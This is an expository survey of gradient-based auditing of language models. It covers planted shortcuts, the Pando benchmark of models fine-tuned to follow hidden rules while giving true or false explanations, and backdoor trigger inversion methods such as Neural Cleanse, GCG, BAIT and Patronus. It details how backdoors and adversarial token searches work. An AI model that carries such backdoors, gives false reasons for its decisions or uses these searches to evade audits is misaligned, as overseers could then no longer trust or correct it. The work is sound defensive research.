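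The experimenters added examples with a shortcut to each training set, making it 20% larger. For the two-token types, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the token alone did not predict the label. To check that the classifiers had learned the shortcut, they tested them on texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. Classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate.

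The main measure was precision, which for a shortcut of *k* tokens is the share of a method's *k* highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. A method that always ranks only one token of a two-token shortcut in its top two scores 0.5. The table gives the results for single sentences.

| Method | BERT: single, context, ordered | LSTM: single, context, ordered |
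|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.51 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.41, 0.44, 0.42 | 0.28, 0.23, 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.76, 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29, 0.58, 0.31 | 1.00, 0.72, 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.71, 0.58, 0.71 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies of the text | 0.98, 0.88, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.84, 0.85 |

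The length of the gradient did almost perfectly on BERT, where its lowest score on any dataset was 0.87, for the token in context in full reviews. On the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT, but its LSTM score fell from perfect on single tokens to 0.35 for the token in context in full reviews. A developer who chose gradient times input for BERT because it scored perfectly on an LSTM with a one-token shortcut would have picked one of the worst methods.

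Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging a token's derivatives instead of taking the length of its gradient reduced precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative derivatives cancel, as they did in Hao's tests. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team's averages ranked one-token shortcuts first only 12% to 13% of the time. Changing the baseline for integrated gradients also changed their precision on BERT, which for one-token shortcuts in full reviews was 0.99 with mask tokens, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.

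Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision on BERT in all nine tests, which is odd for two different methods. Layer normalisation may explain this. BERT applies it to each token's vector before the first layer, which hides the effect of scaling the vector. If the experimenters took gradients before that step, the extra points used by integrated gradients would add nothing, because they are scaled copies of the input.

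These tests were easy because the shortcut tokens had no other meaning and the scoring used the correct number of tokens, which an auditor would not know. Each test also used only one trained model. Still, the results show that an auditor can use gradients to find a planted cue in a transformer's input, provided they reduce each token's gradient to a score in a suitable way.

### Decision rules that a model may misreport

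An auditor can also ask a language model for its reasons. If the model answers honestly, a white-box tool may seem to have found the rule when asking the model would have been enough. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and designed Pando to control for it by varying how truthfully the models explain themselves.

Each model makes one kind of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Five of the ten fields in a description have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are whole numbers, such as the price. The planted rule is a decision tree, a sequence of tests in which each result determines the next test. A tree of depth two might test a car's condition and then its price, and answer yes for cheap used cars and expensive new ones and no for the rest. Each path through a tree of depth *d* tests the same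 *d* fields and ends in one of 2ᵈ leaves, each of which holds an answer. The experimenters chose these answers randomly, keeping yes and no roughly balanced.

The experimenters fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples for each rule. The training descriptions used about 1,000 sentence templates and the audit used a new one, so a model could not succeed by memorising the wording. They kept only models that followed the rule more than 95% of the time. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give only the answer, and a third to give a false reason. The false reasons came from a second tree that used none of the real rule's fields, but the models trained on them still gave the right answers.

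The audit works as follows. An agent receives ten random descriptions with the model's answers, and usually the output of one tool on the same ten descriptions. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, writes down the rule it infers. A second language model, GPT-4.1, applies that rule to 90 further descriptions, and accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the audited model's answers. Zhong and colleagues also score which fields the inferred rule names, using F1:

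F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Precision here is the share of the fields the agent named that are in the real rule, and recall is the share of the real rule's fields that the agent named.

The gradient tool differentiates the logit difference between "yes" and "no", then sums the lengths of the token gradients in a field. RelP uses its altered backward pass instead. The other white-box tools do not score the input fields directly. The logit lens applies the model's final layer to activations from earlier layers, producing a list of tokens at each layer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing links such features into a graph from input to output. As a black-box alternative, the auditor starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets the model continue.

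| Information added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation | Field F1, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 73.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 63.2% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
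| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. When they gave false reasons, asking was slightly worse than relying on the examples alone. The loss was probably small because GPT-5.1 could check a false reason against ten correct answers. GPT-5.1 still named the fields from the false rule in 21.8% of opportunities, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance. The agents with gradients didn't show this bias, since their tools did not use the explanation.

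RelP and the plain gradient were the only white-box tools that consistently helped. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either side of each accuracy, so RelP's lead over the examples alone is fairly clear, but the plain gradient's is less certain. RelP's lead was largest when information was scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it was just over ten points, both for models without explanations and those with false ones.

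### Naming the fields without recovering the rule

Accuracy fell steeply as the rules became more complex. The table covers the models without explanations.

| Agent and measure | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, accuracy | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Gradient, accuracy | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% |
| Examples alone, accuracy | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
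| RelP, field F1 | 98.6% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 56.7% |
| Gradient, field F1 | 97.5% | 83.7% | 64.9% | 48.3% |
| Examples alone, field F1 | 92.5% | 75.5% | 44.5% | 34.0% |

At depth four, every method that used a language model scored between 57% and 61%. Copying the answer of the most similar labelled example, which requires no language model, scored 59.0%. RelP still beat using the examples alone by almost 23 points at naming the rule's fields, about the same lead as at depth three. Of the fields its agent named, 81% were in the rule, but the agent named only 46% of the rule's fields.

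Knowing the fields helps less at depth four because the agent also needs the thresholds and the answer at each leaf. If the 16 leaves are equally likely, ten random descriptions reach fewer than eight of them on average. Even an agent that knew every field and threshold would have to guess on descriptions from the other leaves, limiting its accuracy to about 74%. The agents fell well short of that, so the small number of examples only partly explains their low accuracy.

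The way GPT-5.1 used the scores also contributed to errors in the audits. In one audit of a depth-three model, the three fields in the rule had the highest average scores: drivetrain (14.2), horsepower (12.4) and colour (7.7). GPT-5.1 was told to start with a simple rule, and it stopped at one that used only drivetrain and colour and was 75% accurate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure a "tool-to-agent gap".

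### How much a white-box tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any white-box tool can contribute. Let *D* be the labelled examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new description and *Y* the model's answer to it. Write Acc* for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

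The last term, conditional mutual information, measures how much *W* reveals about the answer to someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*.

The proof starts from the best predictor without the tool. If the probability of yes is *p*, this predictor chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability

½ + |p − ½|.

The tool's output changes the probability from *p* to *p′*, so the chance of being right can rise by at most |p′ − p|. Pinsker's inequality limits the average size of these changes to the square root of half the information, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If *W* carries 0.02 nats, the average gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points.

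If the model states its full rule truthfully, *W* adds no information and the limit is zero. A test that doesn't ask the model for its rule can therefore make a white-box tool look more useful than it is. But the limit applies to the best possible predictor. GPT-5.1 may overlook a pattern in the ten examples until a tool points to the right field, so a measured gain doesn't prove that the tool supplied new information.

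One of their baselines suggests how large this effect could be. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten answers, and predicts by a majority vote among the rest. It uses no language model and has no access to the audited model's internals, yet it reached 77.1% on the models without explanations. GPT-5.1 reached 75.0% on the same examples and 77.9% with the gradient. On the models with false explanations, the baseline reached 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%.

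The tree-voting baseline has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree with at most four levels, which GPT-5.1 did not know. Even so, a better search through the same examples can match most of the plain gradient's gain in accuracy. Field F1 gives stronger evidence that gradients help. On the models without explanations, tree voting scored 68.0%, compared with 73.6% for the plain gradient and 78.4% for RelP, so the gradients probably did supply information about the fields that was hard to get from the answers.

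An auditing agent can also combine gradients with a search for rules. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditing agent. The best version combined RelP scores and the model's own explanation with a list of one-field rules fitted to the ten examples. Accuracy rose from 80.7% with RelP alone to 82.7% on the car models, and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other two kinds of decision. Claude Code discarded more than 45 of its 78 experiments, including attempts with sparse autoencoders, attention weights and the logit lens. It found no new source of information as useful as gradients.

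### What the scores vary with

To find out why gradients helped and the other tools did not, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores directly, without a language model to interpret them. For each of the 80 car models without explanations, they scored the five fields with two possible values on each description. For the logit lens, the score was the average logit of the field's name, such as "condition". For the sparse autoencoders, it was the total activation of features whose descriptions mention the field.

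They then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain, first using only which field a score belongs to, then adding the field's value, and finally adding whether the field is in the model's rule.

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
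| Sparse autoencoder, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Logit-lens scores depended mostly on the field itself. Some field names had higher logits than others in every model, whatever the rule, presumably because of what Gemma had learned before fine-tuning. RelP scores depended mainly on whether the field was in the rule. A gradient alone is not enough, since the descriptions of the features ranked by gradient almost never mentioned anything about cars.

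In a second analysis, Zhong and colleagues measured how often each of the ten fields scored higher in a model whose rule used the field than in a model whose rule did not. The average was 90% for RelP, 85% for the gradient and 50%, or chance, for the logit lens. An auditor with a single model has a harder task, because they must compare the scores of different fields, such as price and colour, rather than the score of one field across models.

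Identifying which fields a model's rule uses is harder with the plain gradient than with RelP, because some fields have higher scores regardless of the rule. The average gradient score for price was 45.6 in models that ignored it, while the average for colour was only 25.8 in models that used it. This may be partly because a price takes up more tokens and a field's score is a sum over its tokens. RelP had less of this problem. Each field's average RelP score when it was in the rule was above the highest average for any unused field, although sometimes only slightly (7.7 for seat capacity, compared with 7.3 for an unused price).

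Scores from a single description can also mislead. One model answered yes whenever a car's fuel economy was 32 miles per gallon or less. On a car with 35, RelP gave fuel economy a score of 43.1, compared with 17.0 for horsepower. On a car with 30, fuel economy scored only 2.5, below price, horsepower and year. This could be because the logit difference flattens out on the yes side, as in the saturation examples. Averaged over all ten descriptions, fuel economy scored highest, at 20.7 compared with 9.8 for horsepower, and the agent recovered the rule.

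### How far the result reaches

Pando tests whether an auditor can find out what a model's answers depend on. A rule planted in the model determines its answer to every description, and every field the rule uses appears in the text. The results therefore do not show whether an auditor could find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the ten descriptions.

The auditor also had to work with ten randomly chosen descriptions. When Claude Code proposed changing a field to see whether the answer changed, the experimenters told it that the rules did not allow new or modified inputs. They used this method themselves to establish which fields were relevant, resampling each field 10,000 times with the others fixed and counting it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. An auditor who can compute gradients can nearly always run the model on modified inputs too, so a fairer test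 of gradients' practical value would compare them with a modest number of field changes.

When an input has only ten clearly separated fields, changing them one at a time would probably work better than using gradients. Gradients should be more useful on long documents, where an auditor would not know which of thousands of tokens to change first. Pando does not test this, because its descriptions are only one or a few sentences long.

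The size of the advantage also depends on the format. When Zhong and colleagues trained car models on a single prose format and audited them in the same format, RelP's lead over the examples alone was 2.2 points and the plain gradient's was 0.5. When they used a list of field names and values instead, RelP's lead was 5.2 points and the plain gradient's was larger, at 6.3.

### Retraining the models

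Pando's models all shared a small base model and the same kind of supervised fine-tuning. This may matter, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily white-box tools detect a planted habit varies greatly with the training method. The study used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in any military context, and matched how strongly the models showed each habit. It tested the logit lens and three other tools but not input gradients, so it does not show whether Pando's ranking would change with other training methods. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also questions whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

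Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested Pando more directly and found that the original training had damaged the models. On a standard test of conversation, the car models without explanations scored 86% as well as the base model, and one of them produced no output when asked for a reason. Black-box questioning might therefore work better on undamaged models than it did on these. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules in 80 new models using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The new models followed the rules as accurately as the originals and stayed closer to the base model in conversation and reasoning style.

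They then reran nine of Pando's methods on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most where retraining had most improved a model's general abilities. Four measures of model quality accounted for 25% of the variation in the logit lens's change in accuracy, beyond what depth explained, but for only 1% for the plain gradient. The figure for RelP was 14%, which was not significant after correction for the number of methods tested. The logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models, but there is no sign of such an effect for the plain gradient.

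Wang and colleagues also found that many of the rules were simpler than their depth implies. Because the answers at the leaves are random, some tests don't affect the result. Ten of the 20 depth-two rules they examined reduced to a single field, as did two of the 20 depth-three rules. The accuracy of about 90% at depth two therefore partly reflects one-field rules. Even at depth four, the best one-field rule matched 70.5% of a model's answers on average, almost ten points more than RelP's agent had achieved across Pando's three kinds of decision. Wang and colleagues chose that rule using all 100 answers, so an auditor with only ten answers could not expect to match it, but it shows how much simple structure the agents missed.

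Repeated audits of the same model could also give very different results. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on a depth-one model, and it recovered the rule every time. On a depth-three model whose rule used fuel economy, interior and horsepower, five runs produced five different incorrect rules. Three combined the interior with the price, and one used only fuel economy. The five rules' accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%, a spread many times larger than RelP's average lead in Pando.

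## Can gradients find a trigger nobody has seen?

The models in the last section followed their hidden rule in every answer. With a backdoor and no triggered input, an auditor has no unusual output to explain, and has to search for an input that produces one. Each step of that search, which the first section introduced, is

x_new = x + η · ∂S/∂x,

where x is the current input, S is the score of the suspected payload and η sets the size of the step.

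In trigger inversion, researchers search for one pattern that produces the payload on a whole set of ordinary inputs, because a trigger works on many inputs. A pattern that works on only one input is weak evidence of a trigger, since small changes tailored to one image can make a classifier misclassify it even if nobody has planted anything in the model.

### Finding a patch in an image

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a trigger inversion method for image classifiers. The auditor has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but has no triggered images and does not know which class the trigger makes the model predict.

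The search adjusts two things. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for every position, which sets how far the pattern covers the image there:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The mask value m sets how much the pattern replaces each pixel of the image, from not at all at 0 to completely at 1. If m is 0.2, an image value of 100 and a pattern value of 200 blend to 120. Because m can vary continuously, the search can use gradients to grow or shrink the patch.

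For a suspected class t, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · Σ m

over the clean images. The first term is small when the model f assigns the patched images to class t. The second is a penalty on the size of the patch. Without it, the search could cover every image with a picture of class t, which would work on any classifier. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs, so that more than 99% of the patched images still go to class t. The result is roughly the smallest patch that turns any image into class t.

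The auditor does not know the payload, but a classifier has only as many possible payloads as it has classes, so the search can run once for each. For a normal class, the patch has to be fairly large to override whatever the image shows. For the backdoor's class, it need be no larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a class with an unusually small patch, using

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD).

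MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. Unlike a standard deviation, it hardly changes when one size is extreme. Suppose the patches for five classes have sizes 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100, the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The index is 80/14.8, or about 5.4, for the first class and about 1.3 for the last. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

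The tests covered six backdoored models that recognised digits, road signs or faces. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and in the other two the trigger covered 7%. All six models had an index above 3, while the six matching clean models were all below 2. The method also picked out the right class each time, although it wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a model that recognised 1,283 faces and one in another face model.

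These results suggest that clean inputs can give a search enough gradient to follow. In the model with 1,283 faces, when classes were ranked by patch size, the backdoor's class had settled near its final rank after about 12 steps. The gradient on clean images must therefore have pointed towards the backdoor quite early. Wang and colleagues used this to shorten the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3. They ran a short search for every class, then finished it only for the 100 most suspicious and another 100 for comparison.

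### Triggers that are not small patches

The outlier test relies on the trigger being smaller than the patches that normal classes need. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square trigger in the road-sign model, detection failed for squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. In a model that distinguishes 1,283 faces, normal classes needed larger patches, and the method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image. The limit was 18% in a model that distinguishes ten digits.

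The test also depends on most classes having no backdoor. In the road-sign model, it became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual. The search still recovered a patch resembling the trigger for every affected class, so an auditor who looks at the patches as well as the index could detect a backdoored model that the index misses.

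A backdoor may also work only on images from one class, such as stop signs. A search for a single patch that works on every class may then find no small one. The remedy is to search separately for each pair of starting and target classes, which multiplies the work by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit-recognition model and found the backdoor.

A smaller mask doesn't help when the trigger isn't a patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches of this kind miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. Such a trigger alters every pixel, but it may be a simple change in the network's internal features. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) therefore searches the network's activations instead of the image's pixels, and reports good results for several ways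 of putting a trigger into an image.

### Swapping tokens

Because a token cannot change slightly, as a pixel can, a search through text has to jump from one token to another. *HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of such a jump. If v is the current token, w a possible replacement and g the gradient of the score at that position, then

estimated change in score = (e_w − e_v) · g.

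This is the straight-line approximation from the first section, applied to the whole distance between two embeddings. *HotFlip* used it to find single-character changes that make a text classifier fail, but it also works for tokens. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that estimating the best swap takes one forward pass and one backward pass. With ten positions to fill and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every swap would take about 500,000 forward passes.

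The approximation is often poor, because embeddings can be far apart. Suppose each token has an embedding of two numbers (x, y), and the payload's score depends on the token at one position through

s = 4x + y − x².

The current token, A, has the embedding (1, 0) and a score of 3. The gradient of the score is (4 − 2x, 1), which is (2, 1) at A.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
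|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 0) | +6 | −3 |
| C | (2, 1) | +3 | +2 |
| D | (0, 1) | −1 | −2 |

The estimate for B is (4 − 1) · 2 + 0 · 1 = 6, so B looks like the best swap. But the score peaks at x = 2 and B overshoots it, lowering the score from 3 to 0. If the search runs the model on the two candidates with the highest estimates, B and C, it gets their actual scores and chooses C.

Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, combines the estimate with this kind of check. An auditor who suspects a particular payload can use it for trigger inversion as follows:

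1. Collect some ordinary prompts, and add the same string of arbitrary tokens to each. This string is the candidate trigger.
2. Run the model and compute the loss, which is the negative log probability of the payload, summed over the prompts. A backward pass then gives the gradient at each position in the candidate trigger.
3. At each position, use the gradient to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary, and keep a shortlist of those that should lower the loss most.
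4. Draw a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, run the model on each, and record the actual loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the model produces the payload on most of the prompts or the computing budget runs out.

The forward passes in step 4 correct estimates that were too high, as with token B, but they can't correct an underestimate that keeps a token off the shortlist, because only shortlisted tokens are tested. This matters for triggers of several tokens, since the right token may have almost no effect until most of the others are in place.

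### Searching for a kind of behaviour

An auditor may worry about a kind of behaviour without having an exact output in mind. For such cases, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes a search over prompts and outputs together. The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that scores how well a prompt x and an output o fit the behaviour. For instance, φ could be high if a harmless prompt names a celebrity and the output is toxic, or if the prompt is in French and the output is in English.

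The model must also actually give that output, at least when it always picks its most probable next token. This condition has no useful gradient, so Jones and colleagues maximise

φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

instead, where p(o | x) is the probability the model gives to the output after the prompt. If that probability is above one half, every token in the output must have a probability above one half at its own step, so the model is certain to choose it. In practice the model often produced the output even when the probability was much lower.

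Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time in the prompt or the output. It differs from a plain *HotFlip* search in how it scores a change to the output. An output token affects the probability of later tokens and also has its own probability given the tokens before it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding captures only the effect on later tokens, so it is zero for the last token of the output. ARCA therefore takes the token's own probability directly from the model's predictions, which one forward pass gives for the whole vocabulary. It uses gradients only for the rest of the objective, and averages them over several randomly chosen tokens because an estimate made at the current token is less accurate for tokens far from it. It then computes the exact objective for the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best.

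Jones and colleagues applied ARCA to GPT-2 and GPT-J, two language models that were small even by 2023 standards. ARCA found hundreds of prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic statements about celebrities, and strings of French words that the model continued in English. It succeeded more consistently than two earlier search methods. Many of the prompts that made GPT-2 fail also caused similar failures in the larger GPT-3.

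Nobody had planted these behaviours, so the experiments show that a gradient search can find real failures, but not what share of them it misses. Many of the prompts were also close to gibberish, such as "estchef tenant", which GPT-2 continued with "in the city", and a user is unlikely to type that. The auditor still has to describe the behaviour well enough to score it. A toxicity score would not lead the search to a backdoor that makes the model politely recommend voting for somebody.

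### When the payload is unknown

The central difficulty for trigger inversion in language models is that the gradient shows how to make a chosen output more likely, but an auditor seldom knows which output to choose. *Neural Cleanse* could try every class, but a language model's payload can be any text, such as a short endorsement of a politician, an example given in *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, possible payloads of seven tokens, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

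Shen and colleagues first tried to search for the trigger and the payload together. A trigger should make the model respond similarly to different prompts, so they changed the candidate trigger until the model's next-token predictions agreed across prompts. They took the most probable token as the first token of the payload, added it to each prompt, and repeated the process for the next token. The trigger also had to keep producing the payload tokens already chosen.

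The search did not converge. In one test on LLaMA2-7B, they planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran GCG and three other search methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss jumped up and down, especially when a new payload token was added, and ended at about 4.5 for all four methods. The real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1, so every method missed a far better solution. A likely reason is that if the first payload token is wrong, every later gradient points towards a trigger for the wrong text.

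BAIT avoids the problem by searching for the payload alone. Language models learn to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so a model trained on a backdoor also learns to predict each part of the payload from the parts before it. If an auditor adds the payload's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model will often produce the rest of the payload without any trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect is. Let ε be the share of training examples that contain the backdoor, m the length of the payload, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the trained model gives to the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β the corresponding probability for normal responses to normal prompts. Once the first t − 1 tokens of the payload are in place, the average probability of the next one is at least about

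ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

The second term in the denominator covers ordinary training examples that contain the same words. It is tiny because it spreads a small probability over the whole vocabulary. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a vocabulary of about 128,000, it is roughly one millionth, and the bound stays at 0.78 or higher for every token. The opening of the payload is so rare in normal text that it predicts the rest of the payload almost as well as the trigger does. The derivation assumes that the payload never occurs in the normal training data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, and that the true probability may then be lower than the bound.

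The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as the payload's first token. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions over them, and extends the text one token at a time. If the token begins a payload, the model produces the same continuation across prompts. Otherwise, the continuations depend on the prompt and no token has a high average probability. Shen and colleagues score each text by the average probability of its tokens and flag the model if any text scores above 0.9.

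Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so always taking the most probable token can lead to the wrong sentence. One planted payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so taking the most probable token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored 0.37. To avoid this, BAIT looks one token further ahead when the choice is moderately uncertain. "Kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most probable token after "We are" had 0.17, so the scan chose "have". When the predictions are very uncertain, BAIT drops the first token it started from and tries the next one.

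The table compares BAIT with five gradient-based searches on 122 open models, some backdoored and some clean. The measure is AUROC, as in the tests on image classifiers, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.60 | 15 minutes |
| UAT | 0.60 | 32 minutes |
| GCG | 0.62 | 18 minutes |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 16 minutes |
| DBS | 0.64 | 19 minutes |
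| BAIT | 0.98 | 13 minutes |

At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It made no mistakes on 20 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. BAIT uses only the probabilities of output tokens, not gradients, so Shen and colleagues could scan three of OpenAI's closed models after fine-tuning backdoors into them. It flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

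This is a poor result for gradients, but it does not show how well they would find a trigger for a known payload. All five searches had to guess the payload as they went, using the procedure that had failed to converge. BAIT never finds the trigger, but in principle it could supply a payload, and GCG could then search for the trigger. Shen and colleagues expect that search to be hard too, because one string has to work on every prompt and make the model produce every token of the payload in order.

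BAIT also depends on the payload being more or less fixed text. Its tests mostly use backdoors that give the same response to every triggered prompt. If a trigger makes a model write subtly worse code or become more flattering, there is no single sentence for the scan to find.

An auditor may sometimes be able to recover both the trigger and the payload from the model's memory. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), backdoored models can often be made to repeat whole poisoned training examples, which contain both, along with the prompt. This would also narrow the search for the trigger.

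### Triggers that make different texts look alike

Some backdoors have no payload text. Developers often download a general language model such as BERT and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the general model cannot know what that task will be, so the trigger instead moves the model's representation of a text to a fixed place. This representation is the vector that later layers will use for the task. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) searches for triggers of this type.

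They measured the cosine similarity of these vectors in a clean BERT and a backdoored one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Vectors compared | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary texts | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Two texts containing the trigger | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Texts with and without the trigger | 0.97 | 0.08 |

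Adding the trigger words barely changes a text's vector in the clean model, but in the backdoored model it replaces the vector with one that is almost the same for every text. The search can therefore look for tokens that pull the vectors of different texts together and away from those of ordinary texts, without specifying a particular output.

Because such backdoors usually have several triggers, *Patronus* searches for several at once. It adds each candidate trigger to a set of ordinary texts and keeps one set unchanged. For a text i and another text p from the same set, the loss is

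−log [e^(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ e^(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)],

where each z is a text's vector scaled to length 1, the sum runs over all the other texts, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is low when texts with the same candidate trigger have similar vectors and all other pairs do not. The search lowers it by swapping tokens according to the *HotFlip* estimate. A final check adds each candidate to clean texts and confirms that it moves them away from their old vectors and towards one another.

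Zhao and colleagues tested the search on 436 backdoored models built from eight kinds of language model. It found at least one trigger in every model of seven kinds and in 98.3% of models of the eighth. The test included only backdoored models, so it does not show how often the search would flag a clean one. The criterion was also fairly lenient, since finding one trigger counted as a detection.

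In a second test, Zhao and colleagues measured how many triggers the search recovered from models that each had six. After five rounds, it had found 99% to 100% of the single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers. The whole words were rare ones that the software splits into multiple tokens, such as "pulchritude", which becomes four. The researchers think the gradient signal is weaker for these words because the backdoor is spread over a combination of tokens. To avoid meaningless combinations, the search for words used a fixed list of 7,000, so it could not have found a word outside the list.

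*Patronus* succeeded with much the same idea that failed in the BAIT experiments, which was to make the model treat different prompts alike. It probably succeeded because its task was easier. *Patronus* had to match a single vector using one token or one word. The search in the BAIT experiments had to find a string of ten tokens that would produce a whole sentence, and each token of that sentence changed the target of the next stage.

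### Classifiers with a short list of answers

When a language model serves as a classifier, the auditor can again try every possible payload. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two. But ordinary words also change the answer, which complicates the search. Adding "captivating" to a bad review makes "positive" more likely in any competent model, even one without a backdoor.

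Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, show how badly such words can interfere. They trained Flan-T5-small, a small model from Google, to classify film reviews, with a backdoor that makes it answer "positive" when the review comes with the phrase "Tell me seriously". They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens z by how strongly each pushed other reviews towards the target class t:

M(z) = average of [p(true class) − p(t)], with z added to the prompt.

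A low M means a strong push. "Effective" ranked first, and most of the other top tokens were also words of praise. "Seriously" ranked 830th. A clean model gave a similar list, so an auditor could not tell from the strength of the push which model had the backdoor.

A list of forbidden words may not solve this, because it can also remove the trigger. The word "seriously" on its own led the backdoored model to answer "positive" with a probability of at least 0.98, so a rule that excluded words that made "positive" highly likely would exclude it too.

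Li and colleagues instead look at how a word changes the answer. Let φ(x) be the activations in one of the model's layers for a review x from another class, and let x′ be a review from the target class. They compare two directions:

C(z) = average cosine similarity between φ(x with z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x).

A word of praise moves a bad review's activations towards those of good reviews, so C is high. A backdoor trigger reaches the same answer by another route, so C is low. The search then minimises

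J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z).

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 · 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 · 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to second.

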